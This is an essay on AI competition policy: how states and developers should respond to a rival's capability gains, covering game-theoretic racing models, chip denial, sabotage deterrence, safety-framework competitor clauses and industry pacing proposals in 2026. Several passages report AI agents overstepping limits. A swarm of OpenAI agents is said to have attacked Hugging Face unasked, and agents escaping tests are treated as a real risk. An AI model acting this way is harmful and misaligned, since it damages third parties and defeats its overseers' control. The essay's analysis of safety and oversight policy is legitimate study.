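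All this was possible at short notice because a plan already existed. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* describes rules that require new commercial equipment for these systems to support the new standards from 2027, and that phase out by 2030 any equipment that cannot. The president had signed an order on this in June. OpenAI and Anthropic brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

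Waiting would have been unusually harmful because spies can copy encrypted files now and read them once they learn how. If a file must stay secret until 2036 and a rival copies it today, new cryptography installed next year will not protect that copy. Each month of delay lets the rival copy more files that it may later be able to read.

Defense still has drawbacks. Mueller notes that a state pays for most protection up front, whether or not an attack ever comes, and that an attacker can look for whatever the state left unprotected. A hasty switch can also go wrong. On November 30, Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on two of the new standards themselves. Outside reviewers judged that the attack would need far more computing than any realistic machine could provide. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that Britain's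 National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to keep to their existing timetable. Two alarming findings became public within a week, and only the one that affected systems in use justified moving faster. Experts concluded from the other that systems should be built so that engineers can replace the cryptography again if they need to.

The NSA called for immediate acceleration, while Britain's NCSC advised most users to take a "measured approach". The NCSC gave organizations with valuable data, critical systems or complex technical dependencies until January 1, 2031, to finish their highest-priority work. The agencies' advice differed partly because the NSA was addressing the owners of military and intelligence systems, while the NCSC was addressing everyone.

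### Matching, and whether to race

A government can match a particular capability without racing to build superintelligence. People confuse the two because the usual argument for a large matching program is that the next lead may be decisive. On this view, the first state to build superintelligence could overwhelm any other, so a state that expects its rival to try has to build it first. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of how a cautious government could reach this conclusion. Suppose the government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, which would be a catastrophe for everyone, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the government holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will choose to build.

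*The Manhattan Trap* accepts that such a lead would be decisive but argues that racing for it is a mistake. Only a very rapid rise in capability could give one state a decisive lead, because rivals would keep pace with gradual progress or step in early. A rapid rise would also leave the least time to learn how to control the system. A state could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. Its rivals might not understand what it was building, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely for anything so large. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Even if the state won, the few people who controlled the system could dominate their own country as easily as other countries.

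If racing is that dangerous, each state should prefer that neither race, but each has to trust the other to hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* illustrates this with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Its expected payoff is 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so it should hold back if q is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent. Even inspections that miss a good deal could give it that much confidence. But if the payoff from mutual restraint is only 3, q has to be above 50 percent, and nobody knows whether 3 or 10 is closer to the true payoff.

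An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects these payoffs because the winner would keep the prize while everyone shared the risk of extinction. Both governments would therefore race even if they believed that the technology was unsafe. This reasoning holds for a government that fears defeat about as much as extinction. The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* depends on leaders thinking that racing is likely to end badly even for the winner, and few have said so.

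Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, and revise them.

| Payoff to a state | Supporters of racing | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lead of one step in capability may not give a state a decisive advantage. The state might need to be fifteen steps ahead, and a rival that saw this coming could steal the model or sabotage the project.

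The revised payoffs support restraint less than they seem to. Racing and restraint both yield 3 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 0. A state therefore never does worse by racing, unless racing also makes the rival more likely to race. The case for restraint depends on that further claim. Suppose the rival holds back 70 percent of the time if the state does, but only 20 percent of the time if the state races. Restraint is then worth 2.1 and racing 1.4. The Cold War evidence is discouraging, since American restraint seldom brought Soviet restraint. That pattern may not hold for a rival that has not yet decided to race, which is how *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes China.

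Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether the racers understand their own interests. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. Their hurry shows that they want the horses, but not whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A rival's haste is therefore poor evidence of whether racing is wise, which removes one argument for racing but does not settle the question.

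The advantage from winning the race may also be smaller than either side of this debate assumes. In the RAND collection, Fearon argues that AI will not make it safe to invade a country with well-protected nuclear forces, and that such a country can answer coercion with nuclear threats of its own. If so, there is less reason to take extreme measures out of fear that China will win the race. Kreps suggests in the same volume that a faster and more open race might be safer, because it would shorten the period of uncertainty. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes developers cut corners. Brundage's worry seems more realistic, because an open race would need rivals to share information just when they have the most reason to hide it.

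These objections apply much more to a crash program for superintelligence than to matching a specific capability. A government that wants a model to find flaws in its own software can use one whatever its rival does. Before paying to match a rival's capability, a government should know how it would use that capability and confirm that no domestic company already has it. If the rival's gain is small, ordinary development will usually match it within a release or two.

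### Denial: Anthropic against Ding

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, argues for slowing China down. It says Chinese developers have the talent to compete but lack computing power, and cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. On this account, Chinese companies stay close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. If the United States closed these routes, it might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which at today's pace means a time horizon 10 to 100 times as long. Anthropic thinks such a lead would let democracies set the rules, reduce the pressure to skip safety tests and strengthen the American position in talks. It considers the matter urgent because a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years".

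Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes nearly every step of Anthropic's argument in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that all took a long time to change economies. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications and logistics rather than new weapons. He also notes that Anthropic's evidence for "weeks" comes from a discussion of the war in Ukraine, and that AI's role in drones there has been overstated. If AI needs ten years or more to affect national power, China has time to build its own chip industry, and controls may encourage it to. Tighter controls could also make China less willing to cooperate on safety, including on checks built into chips.

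Much of this disagreement is about when AI will shift the balance of power. If it does so in 2028, a lead that year is valuable enough to justify a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2036. If the shift comes in the late 2030s, the United States will face that stronger industry and may have lost its lead by then. Both sides may be right about different capabilities. Anthropic reports that with Mythos, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, so a hacking capability can have effects within weeks. A new way of supplying an army still needs vehicles and trained people, so Ding's history is a better guide to how soon it would have effects. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, which is a reason to check its figures against other sources, but it doesn't make its argument wrong.

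Neither side says much about how denial should depend on the size of a gain. Limits on chips can't take back a model that the rival has already trained. They can reduce how many copies the rival runs and slow down its next model, but only over months or years, so denial is a poor emergency response to a jump. After a small gain, a new restriction is out of proportion and invites retaliation. Denial works better as a standing policy that officials revise at scheduled reviews. It also needs a purpose, such as gaining time to replace vulnerable cryptography, and the government should check whether it is using that time.

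### Threatening sabotage, and preventive attack

Some strategists would rather stop a dangerous project than outrun it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a situation it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, so a state that feared a rival's bid for superintelligence could threaten to disable the project. If every major power knew that the others could and would carry out this threat, none would make such a bid. The paper compares the idea to nuclear deterrence and denies that it recommends attacks. For a state that is behind, such a threat would take fewer resources than winning a race and wouldn't depend on trust. It might also give everyone more time to work on safety.

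The main difficulty is that the threat works only if governments agree about what they are preventing. Each has to believe that the others consider superintelligence worth fighting over, and each has to be able to recognize a forbidden project. That is harder than recognizing a missile launch, because one large training run looks much like another from outside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a government might strike a data center because it wrongly believes the feared model is inside.

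They also expect the arrangement to become more dangerous with time. As companies and states protect their projects better, covert and limited measures will stop working, leaving open military force as the only threat. Better algorithms will also let developers do more with fewer chips, so there may eventually be no large site to threaten. The Lowy Institute objects that deterrence fails anyway if the first to finish wins everything, because each state will hurry to deploy even an unsafe system before its rival can.

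A leading state has to assume that others are considering such attacks. Mueller sorts its options into protecting its projects, threatening retaliation and offering reassurance. Threatening retaliation does little to deter covert sabotage, since the victim may not know whom to punish. Reassurance could mean sharing some of the technology or being more open about it. He adds that China may not want to attack, because it could let the United States fund the discovery and then apply the results faster.

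On present evidence, no capability gain by a rival would justify a preventive attack. In theory, such an attack makes sense only when power is shifting quickly and the rising side cannot make a believable promise to compensate the declining side. A government considering one would also have to be confident that the rival's system was close to completion, that it would leave the government defenseless, that neither defending against the system nor matching it would help, and that an attack would do more than delay it. Fearon's argument about nuclear forces makes it doubtful that a nuclear power would be left defenseless. It is also nearly impossible to establish from outside that a system is close to completion, and the knowledge needed to rebuild it would usually survive an attack.

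### The options compared

| Response | After a small gain | After a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying on as planned | The usual choice, if the government keeps its baseline fixed | Only for work that the jump doesn't affect |
| Defensive adaptation | On the planned schedule, or at once if the rival crosses a threshold | At once, even on fairly weak evidence |
| Negotiation | Routine contact, so that a channel exists when a government needs it | An early message about intentions; formal limits take much longer |
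| Matching | Through ordinary development | After verification, for a capability with a clear use |
| Denial | No new measures between reviews | Too slow to help at first; may delay the next model |
| Threatening sabotage | Out of proportion | High risk of misjudgment, and likely to provoke secrecy |
| Preventive attack | No | No, on any evidence an outsider is likely to have |

### A rival one month above trend

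Suppose a government expected a rival's new model to have a 10-hour time horizon, but testers measure 12 hours. This puts the model about one month above trend. By the government's records, the rival was already two months above the fixed line, so the total is now three months. The government holds an extra review when the total reaches six. The nearest task on the government's list, breaking into the software that runs the country's water systems, should need a horizon of about 40 hours. That is 1.7 doublings away, or a little over six months.

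The next regular review is in two months, and protecting the water systems would take three. Officials can therefore wait until the review to decide and still finish about a month before the protection is needed. They record the result, brief the people responsible for water systems and make no public statement.

If the testers found that this 12-hour model could already break into the water systems, because the task was easier than anyone had thought, the advice would reverse, even though the rival was still only one month above trend. The government should start protecting the systems that day, warn allies that use the same software, and tell the rival that it would regard any interference with the systems as hostile. It would still have no reason to start a crash program, because domestic models with similar horizons could probably do the same thing, and engineers could use them to look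 for the flaws.

### A rival eleven months above trend

In the other case, the government again expected 10 hours, but the model reaches 80, about eleven months ahead of trend. Government testers have run it on private tasks that the developer never saw, and the result holds. They put the chance that the jump is real at 90 percent. The 40-hour task is well within the model's range, so the government protects the water systems first, then turns to everything else on the list that needs a horizon under 80 hours. It sends the rival a message within the first week.

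Officials also ask domestic developers what they have not released. If one of them has a model with a 60-hour horizon, the real gap is about six weeks, and the government needs access to that model more than it needs a new program. If the best domestic model is still at 10 hours, officials should seriously consider matching the rival's capability. At 90 percent, further checking is no longer worth the delay, but officials still have to decide whether they want the capability. In this case they do, because their engineers need it to find flaws before the rival's hackers can. They pay for a model for that purpose, without making superintelligence a goal. They leave tighter chip controls for the next review because those controls would not affect a model that already exists.

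Suppose instead that the 80-hour figure comes from the developer's own announcement and rests on familiar tests, and that no outsider has run the model. Perhaps one release in twenty is this far above trend. A developer with a real jump would make such an announcement 90 percent of the time, and one without would do so 10 percent of the time. Of 1,000 releases, 45 would be real jumps with an announcement and 95 would be ordinary releases with one, so the chance that this jump is real is 45 in 140, or 32 percent.

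That figure is above the 20 percent that justifies early protection but far below the 83 percent that justifies an immediate crash program. The government should keep patching and monitoring, postpone all decisions on matching and denial, and give its testers a deadline of perhaps six weeks.

### How the procedure fails

Panic is the most visible failure. The proposals made during a panic are often old, because agencies keep plans ready and present them when a rival's gain frightens people. After Sputnik, supporters of federal aid to schools used the alarm to promote a policy they already wanted, though schools had no bearing on whether Soviet missiles could reach American cities. A drifting baseline is harder to notice because each report is accurate.

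| Failure | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| Panic | Officials propose programs before anyone has tested the model, and the proposals are older than the gain |
| A drifting baseline | Briefings compare the rival only with its last release, and nobody can say where it stood two years ago |
| Copying a capability one doesn't need | The only use anyone can name for it is that the rival has it |
| Waiting for certainty | The deadline for verification keeps moving, and cheap protective work waits with it |
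| Denial by reflex | A new restriction follows each release, and nobody has estimated what it will slow down |
| Assuming that the rival is racing | The evidence consists of speeches, with no sign of matching budgets or projects |
| Treating talks as protection | Agencies put off security work until after a summit |

Copying a rival's capability can look prudent even when the state doesn't need it, because few officials lose their jobs for matching a rival. Officials can test the need by asking what the government would have paid for the capability a week before the rival announced it. If the answer is nothing, they should be able to explain what changed other than the announcement. Sometimes they can, because a rival's success may show that something useful is possible.

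## How an AI developer should choose its response

Companies copy their rivals' capabilities more readily than governments do, because a customer who prefers the rival's model can switch the same day. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT that year and was counting on raising another $100 billion. A few bad months could endanger both the revenue and the fundraising, whereas a government that falls behind in AI for a few months still collects taxes.

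AI developers also have less time to respond than states do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and two more models on November 9, according to Tech Trenches' skeptical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker*. A developer that waited a year to respond, as a state might wait for its next budget, would miss several rounds of releases.

Researchers move between rivals and take their knowledge with them. By December 2025, dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Meta or for Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief. Such moves make a lead harder to keep but also spread safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies then became much more interested in those practices.

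A company can't inspect a rival's models or make the rival join a safety agreement, and American antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to do. A company can delay its own model, but if two competitors agree to delay theirs, a court may treat this as a pact to restrict output, as if two oil companies had agreed to pump less. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the companies that working together on safety could attract regulators' attention. Felstead (2026) warns that the law might prevent a coordinated pause of the kind Anthropic suggested.

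### Two code reds

Google and OpenAI have each declared a "code red", an internal emergency in which staff drop other work to respond to a rival. Google declared one in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The model behind ChatGPT was only slightly newer than ones OpenAI already sold, and Google had comparable chatbots in its laboratories, but the number of people who wanted a chatbot was a surprise. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that Google would otherwise probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, because the product still had a lot of problems.

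Google announced its chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. Bard made a mistake about a space telescope in promotional material, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The first Gemini model followed in December 2023, and users soon found historically inaccurate images and Google search summaries that advised eating glue and rocks. Google announced a rival product within weeks but needed three years to build a model that alarmed OpenAI in return.

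That model was Gemini 3, released in November 2025. Two weeks later, on December 1, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that it was a critical time for ChatGPT. He postponed advertising and other projects, put more resources into improving ChatGPT, and promised that OpenAI would release a reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. Nobody can train and test a frontier model in ten days, so the company was mostly finishing work already under way, much as the US Army did with its first satellite after Sputnik.

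Anthropic faced the same gain by Google and carried on as before. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on December 3 that the company sold mainly to businesses and didn't "have to do any code reds", as reported in Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sounds Alarm on A.I. Firms’ ‘YOLO’ Spending* (2025). His explanation is plausible because Gemini 3 threatened ChatGPT's consumer business more than it threatened Anthropic's sales to companies, though a chief executive has reason to sound calm in public. A developer should therefore consider which of its customers a rival's model would attract, as well as how far above trend the model is.

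The only work OpenAI is known to have postponed was commercial, and there is no public evidence that it shortened the safety tests of its December model. The evidence against Google is stronger. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal Google presentation that proposed a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether AI products were fair and ethical.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025, before OpenAI's code red, that the company had already cut the time it gave testers from months to days, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition. If the report is right, ordinary competition shortened testing more than the emergency did. Like a rival's small gains, small cuts to testing can add up unnoticed.

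### May a company loosen its safeguards if a rival has none?

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and protections they will apply to dangerous models. Several of these frameworks have included a competitor clause, which lets the company relax these measures if a rival's are weaker. The companies revise these documents often, so the date of each clause matters.

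OpenAI stated its clause most openly. When it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done and judge that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to admit the change publicly and remain more careful than the rival.

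Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was vaguer and broader. It said some protections do little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that Google's use of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. This clause could apply even if no rival had released anything dangerous.

Anthropic's policy changed the most. In 2025 the policy let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, as Time magazine reported, Anthropic dropped its central promise not to train more capable models until it could show that its safeguards were adequate. The company now separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.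 It said it would consider delaying its work if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard prevents little harm once the danger is available elsewhere. If anyone can download a rival's model that is good at breaking into networks, a company that withholds the same ability stops few attackers and also keeps it from people who would use it for defense. The argument is strongest when the rival's model can be downloaded, because a rival that only sells access can still fix the problem.

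But a second unguarded model usually adds some risk. It may be cheaper or easier to use, and small increases in risk add up. Suppose one unguarded model creates a 5 percent yearly chance of a major attack, and each further one adds a percentage point. If five more companies each release one, each can truthfully say it adds little, but together they double the risk to 10 percent. OpenAI's condition that it stay more careful than its rival does little to limit this added risk if the rival has no safeguards.

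The argument also fails for models that their developer can't control. If a rival's agents might escape, releasing others that might also escape adds a new danger. A defensible clause would therefore cover only misuse, and only when the rival's model can no longer be withdrawn.

### A model of racing and pacing

Safety frameworks describe what one company will do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would both pace themselves without a government making them. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of capability development so that safety work can keep up.

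In the model, each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and marks how capable a model the world can handle at that moment. (Earlier sections use "threshold" in a different sense.)

While the best model stays at or below the safety threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster could happen at any moment. The chance of one per unit of time, called the hazard, depends on how far the best model is above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, whoever caused it. Until then, each company earns

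profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α is how strongly a company's own progress raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger, so both companies earn more if they advance together.

Because the hazard depends only on the best model, only the leading company can reduce it by slowing down. This supports the part of Anthropic's 2026 policy that ties a delay to being in the lead.

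Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under racing, both companies always advance at full speed. Under pacing, the company that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may go some distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Once the companies are level and at the threshold, both advance at speed g. If they are level but far above it, they race, because waiting for safety would take too long and their existing models would stay dangerous in the meantime.

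Which strategy lasts depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant level of danger at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. The last column of the table uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | What the companies can sustain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing | Below 0.5 |
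| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing | Above 1 |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth both companies get from racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than that, racing is worth the danger. The upper limit is the growth a company gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard is larger than that, a leader gains by slowing for a while even though its rival keeps racing.

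Between the limits, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is at the safety threshold, 0.1 units ahead. Racing is worth 0.345 to the leader, measured against its profit at the start. Slowing until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 if the rival then races on and, by the same arithmetic, 0.370 if it paces too. The leader should try slowing if it thinks the rival is more than about 17 percent likely to pace too.

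Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.45 rules out permanent pacing under the old limits but constant racing under the new ones. If the hazard instead rises steadily from zero, faster safety work still helps but can't rule out racing by itself. In the model g is fixed, but a company can raise it by moving researchers to safety.

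### Hidden models and sudden jumps

A deployment lag gives a company time to cheat. Suppose each company sees the other's progress four months late, and pacing halves a company's speed (g = 0.5). A company that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead worth two months of full-speed progress before the rival notices. If both race from then on, the company that cheated keeps that lead.

With the earlier values and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400 to each company. Cheating is worth about 0.345 if the rival notices almost at once, 0.382 if the lag is 0.3 units of the model's time, and 0.410 if the lag is 1 unit. Pacing therefore cannot be sustained when the lag is longer than about 0.6 units. If the hazard is above the upper limit, pacing can survive a lag of any length, and if it is below the lower limit, pacing fails however short the lag is. Between the limits, companies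 can gain by letting outsiders see their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators who work inside the company, such as METR's.

True jumps are outside the model. Nobody can go faster than speed 1, so a company can always calculate the largest lead its rival could have built up since it last looked. After a real jump, that calculation would be wrong. One can start the model with a rival already far ahead, and the leader then paces only if safety is not too far behind. But the companies never worry about the next jump, and a real leader that did might be less willing to let its rival catch up. (Development also costs nothing in the model, so a laggard never gives up as it does in patent races.)

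The companies in the model also know exactly where the safety threshold is, but Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can even measure the frontier. If two companies disagree about how dangerous their AI models are, one may think it is pacing when the other sees it as racing.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

Fudenberg and Koh were responding to a debate inside the industry. In June 2026, two leaders at Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier development collectively (Quartz, 2026). In July, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them eventually signed. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

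Support was broad but uneven. When akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and chief scientists at several companies were among the signatories.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that, without anyone asking them to, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He said Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and their governments to seek an agreement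 with authoritarian ones.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic had promised only to let others watch it, and that every step that would slow it down depended on someone else. Still, OpenAI matched the promise the same day, when Altman announced that it would admit evaluators on similar terms, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead rival developers, also supported the essay. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable model for just over two weeks after its agents misbehaved. Rivals can therefore match a safety measure as quickly as a product, at least when the measure demands little of them.

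On November 30 Anthropic went further and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It would also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make the next one more capable. Amodei wanted the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days after a large capability gain. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

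Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, so nobody can confirm the delay. Six weeks of progress at the current pace would lengthen a model's time horizon by about 30 percent, which is well within METR's usual margin of error, so a rival couldn't detect the delay by testing Anthropic's models. There is some evidence for it, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

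### Would China slow down?

Neither government welcomed the September essay. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese development.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a formal model in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to the article, probably no one could enforce a speed limit, because satellites could count the missiles that the American-Soviet arms treaties restricted but can't show what a data center is doing.

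Amodei would keep export controls to slow China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the next round of rules that safety advocates want would add perhaps another 1 percent to the burden on developers. Bauschard (2026) accepts in *The Race to What?* that the United States can't stop alone, but asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination.

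These replies are convincing for short delays. If Chinese public models trail by some months, American companies can wait six weeks and still be ahead. But a delay of one or two years would use up the whole lead unless China slowed too or export controls held it back by as much. So a company can justify a short delay on its own, but the longer one Amodei hopes for requires governments.

Mowshowitz also criticizes Anthropic's plan to lead the industry so that it can set an example. Rivals may copy the example, but they also speed up to catch the leader. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

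### Would the leading companies gain?

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing rules would protect large companies, because start-ups can't afford to comply with them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the companies that wanted an exemption from competition law "a cartel by any other name". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down.

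In a reply archived by The Code, Anthropic's side said the company prefers rules that hold back only the best models, not those catching up. The reply cites SB 53, a California law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

Who gains or loses depends on the rule. A limit on the best models takes away the leader's advantage, as pacing does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Expensive tests for everyone would hurt start-ups most. An exemption that let rivals discuss release dates or prices would benefit all the large companies at their customers' expense. Critics are right to be suspicious of pacts between companies, because in the middle region of the model both companies profit more from pacing than from racing. Outsiders might not be able to tell whether a pact protects the public or the companies' profits.

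Altman weakened the case for an exemption by saying that OpenAI didn't need one to begin improving its safety practices. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, went further and said that nothing stopped the companies from slowing down by themselves. That is legally true, but a company that slows down alone may lose money and customers without changing what its rivals do.

### Tests that a company should never shorten

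A company should decide which safety tests to protect before a rival gives it a reason to cut them. Suppose a new model needs four weeks of testing, each week of delay costs $100 million in lost sales, and managers want to finish in one week, which would save $300 million. Suppose also that one model in twenty has a flaw that would do $20 billion of damage, and that the shorter tests would miss half of these flaws. The expected damage is then $500 million, which is more than the company would save. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $50 million, and the cut looks profitable.

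The company should protect its tests for dangers whose harm would fall partly on others. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for mandatory outside testing in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. These are a sensible minimum. The company should also keep monitoring its own agents, securing its models and giving evaluators access. It should run the main tests before its staff use a model, as well as before the model goes on sale, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on a model that OpenAI had not released.

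### After a small gain

If a rival's new model is one month above trend, the company should keep its release dates and find out which customers are leaving and why. It may reorder its product work, lower prices or move computing power from one product to another. It doesn't need a code red, since its own next release will probably close the gap.

A developer should also record how many days each model spends in safety testing and compare every release with a fixed baseline. If testing fell from 60 days to 50, then 42, then 35, each cut would seem modest, but together they would shorten testing by over 40 percent in three releases. Faster tools can justify some of the reduction, provided the tests still find flaws that staff plant to check them.

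### After a jump

If the rival's model is eleven months above trend, the company should first buy access to it and test it on private tasks. A company can often do this within a day, which is an advantage over a government facing a secret weapon. If the rival withholds the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the company can ask the government or the rival's partners what they have seen. It should also check whether the gain is in capability or only in popularity. Google's problem in 2022 was mostly popularity, and a better model alone would not have solved it.

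The company can then postpone advertising, new products and long-term research unrelated to safety. It can release a model early if the model has already passed its tests. Once a model has finished the tests for the four dangers, the company can also offer it to a few trusted customers while other testing continues. If no model is ready, the company should keep to its schedule and accept some lost sales. A company that can't catch up may do better in another part of the market, as Anthropic did by selling to businesses.

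### When to tell the government and rivals

Antitrust law makes it safer to share information about a danger than to share commercial plans. A company can warn a rival about a flaw and explain how to reproduce it, but it should not discuss prices or negotiate release dates without legal permission.

| What the company has found | Tell the government | Tell rivals |
|---|---|---|
| A rival has made an ordinary gain | No need | No need |
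| A rival's model helps users do serious harm | At once if attackers are using it, otherwise if the rival doesn't fix it quickly | Warn that rival privately and at once |
| Its own unreleased model has a dangerous new ability | Before any public announcement, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their cryptography findings | Share a safe way to test for the ability, once the government has had time to respond |
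| Its own agents have escaped from a test | At once, and anyone they have harmed as well | Share the cause and the fix |
| It needs to delay a model for safety | Explain the reason | Announce the decision publicly, without bargaining over dates |

Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Musk has suggested rivals review one another's models before release, and that Hassabis wants an industry-wide standards body to test them. Review by rivals would shorten the deployment lag, but competitors would also learn what is coming and when. An independent body could run the same tests with less risk to trade secrets and competition.

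A company that wants others to believe it has delayed training should give its evaluators the original start date in advance. The evaluators can then confirm when training began, so rivals considering a similar delay don't have to rely on the company's word.
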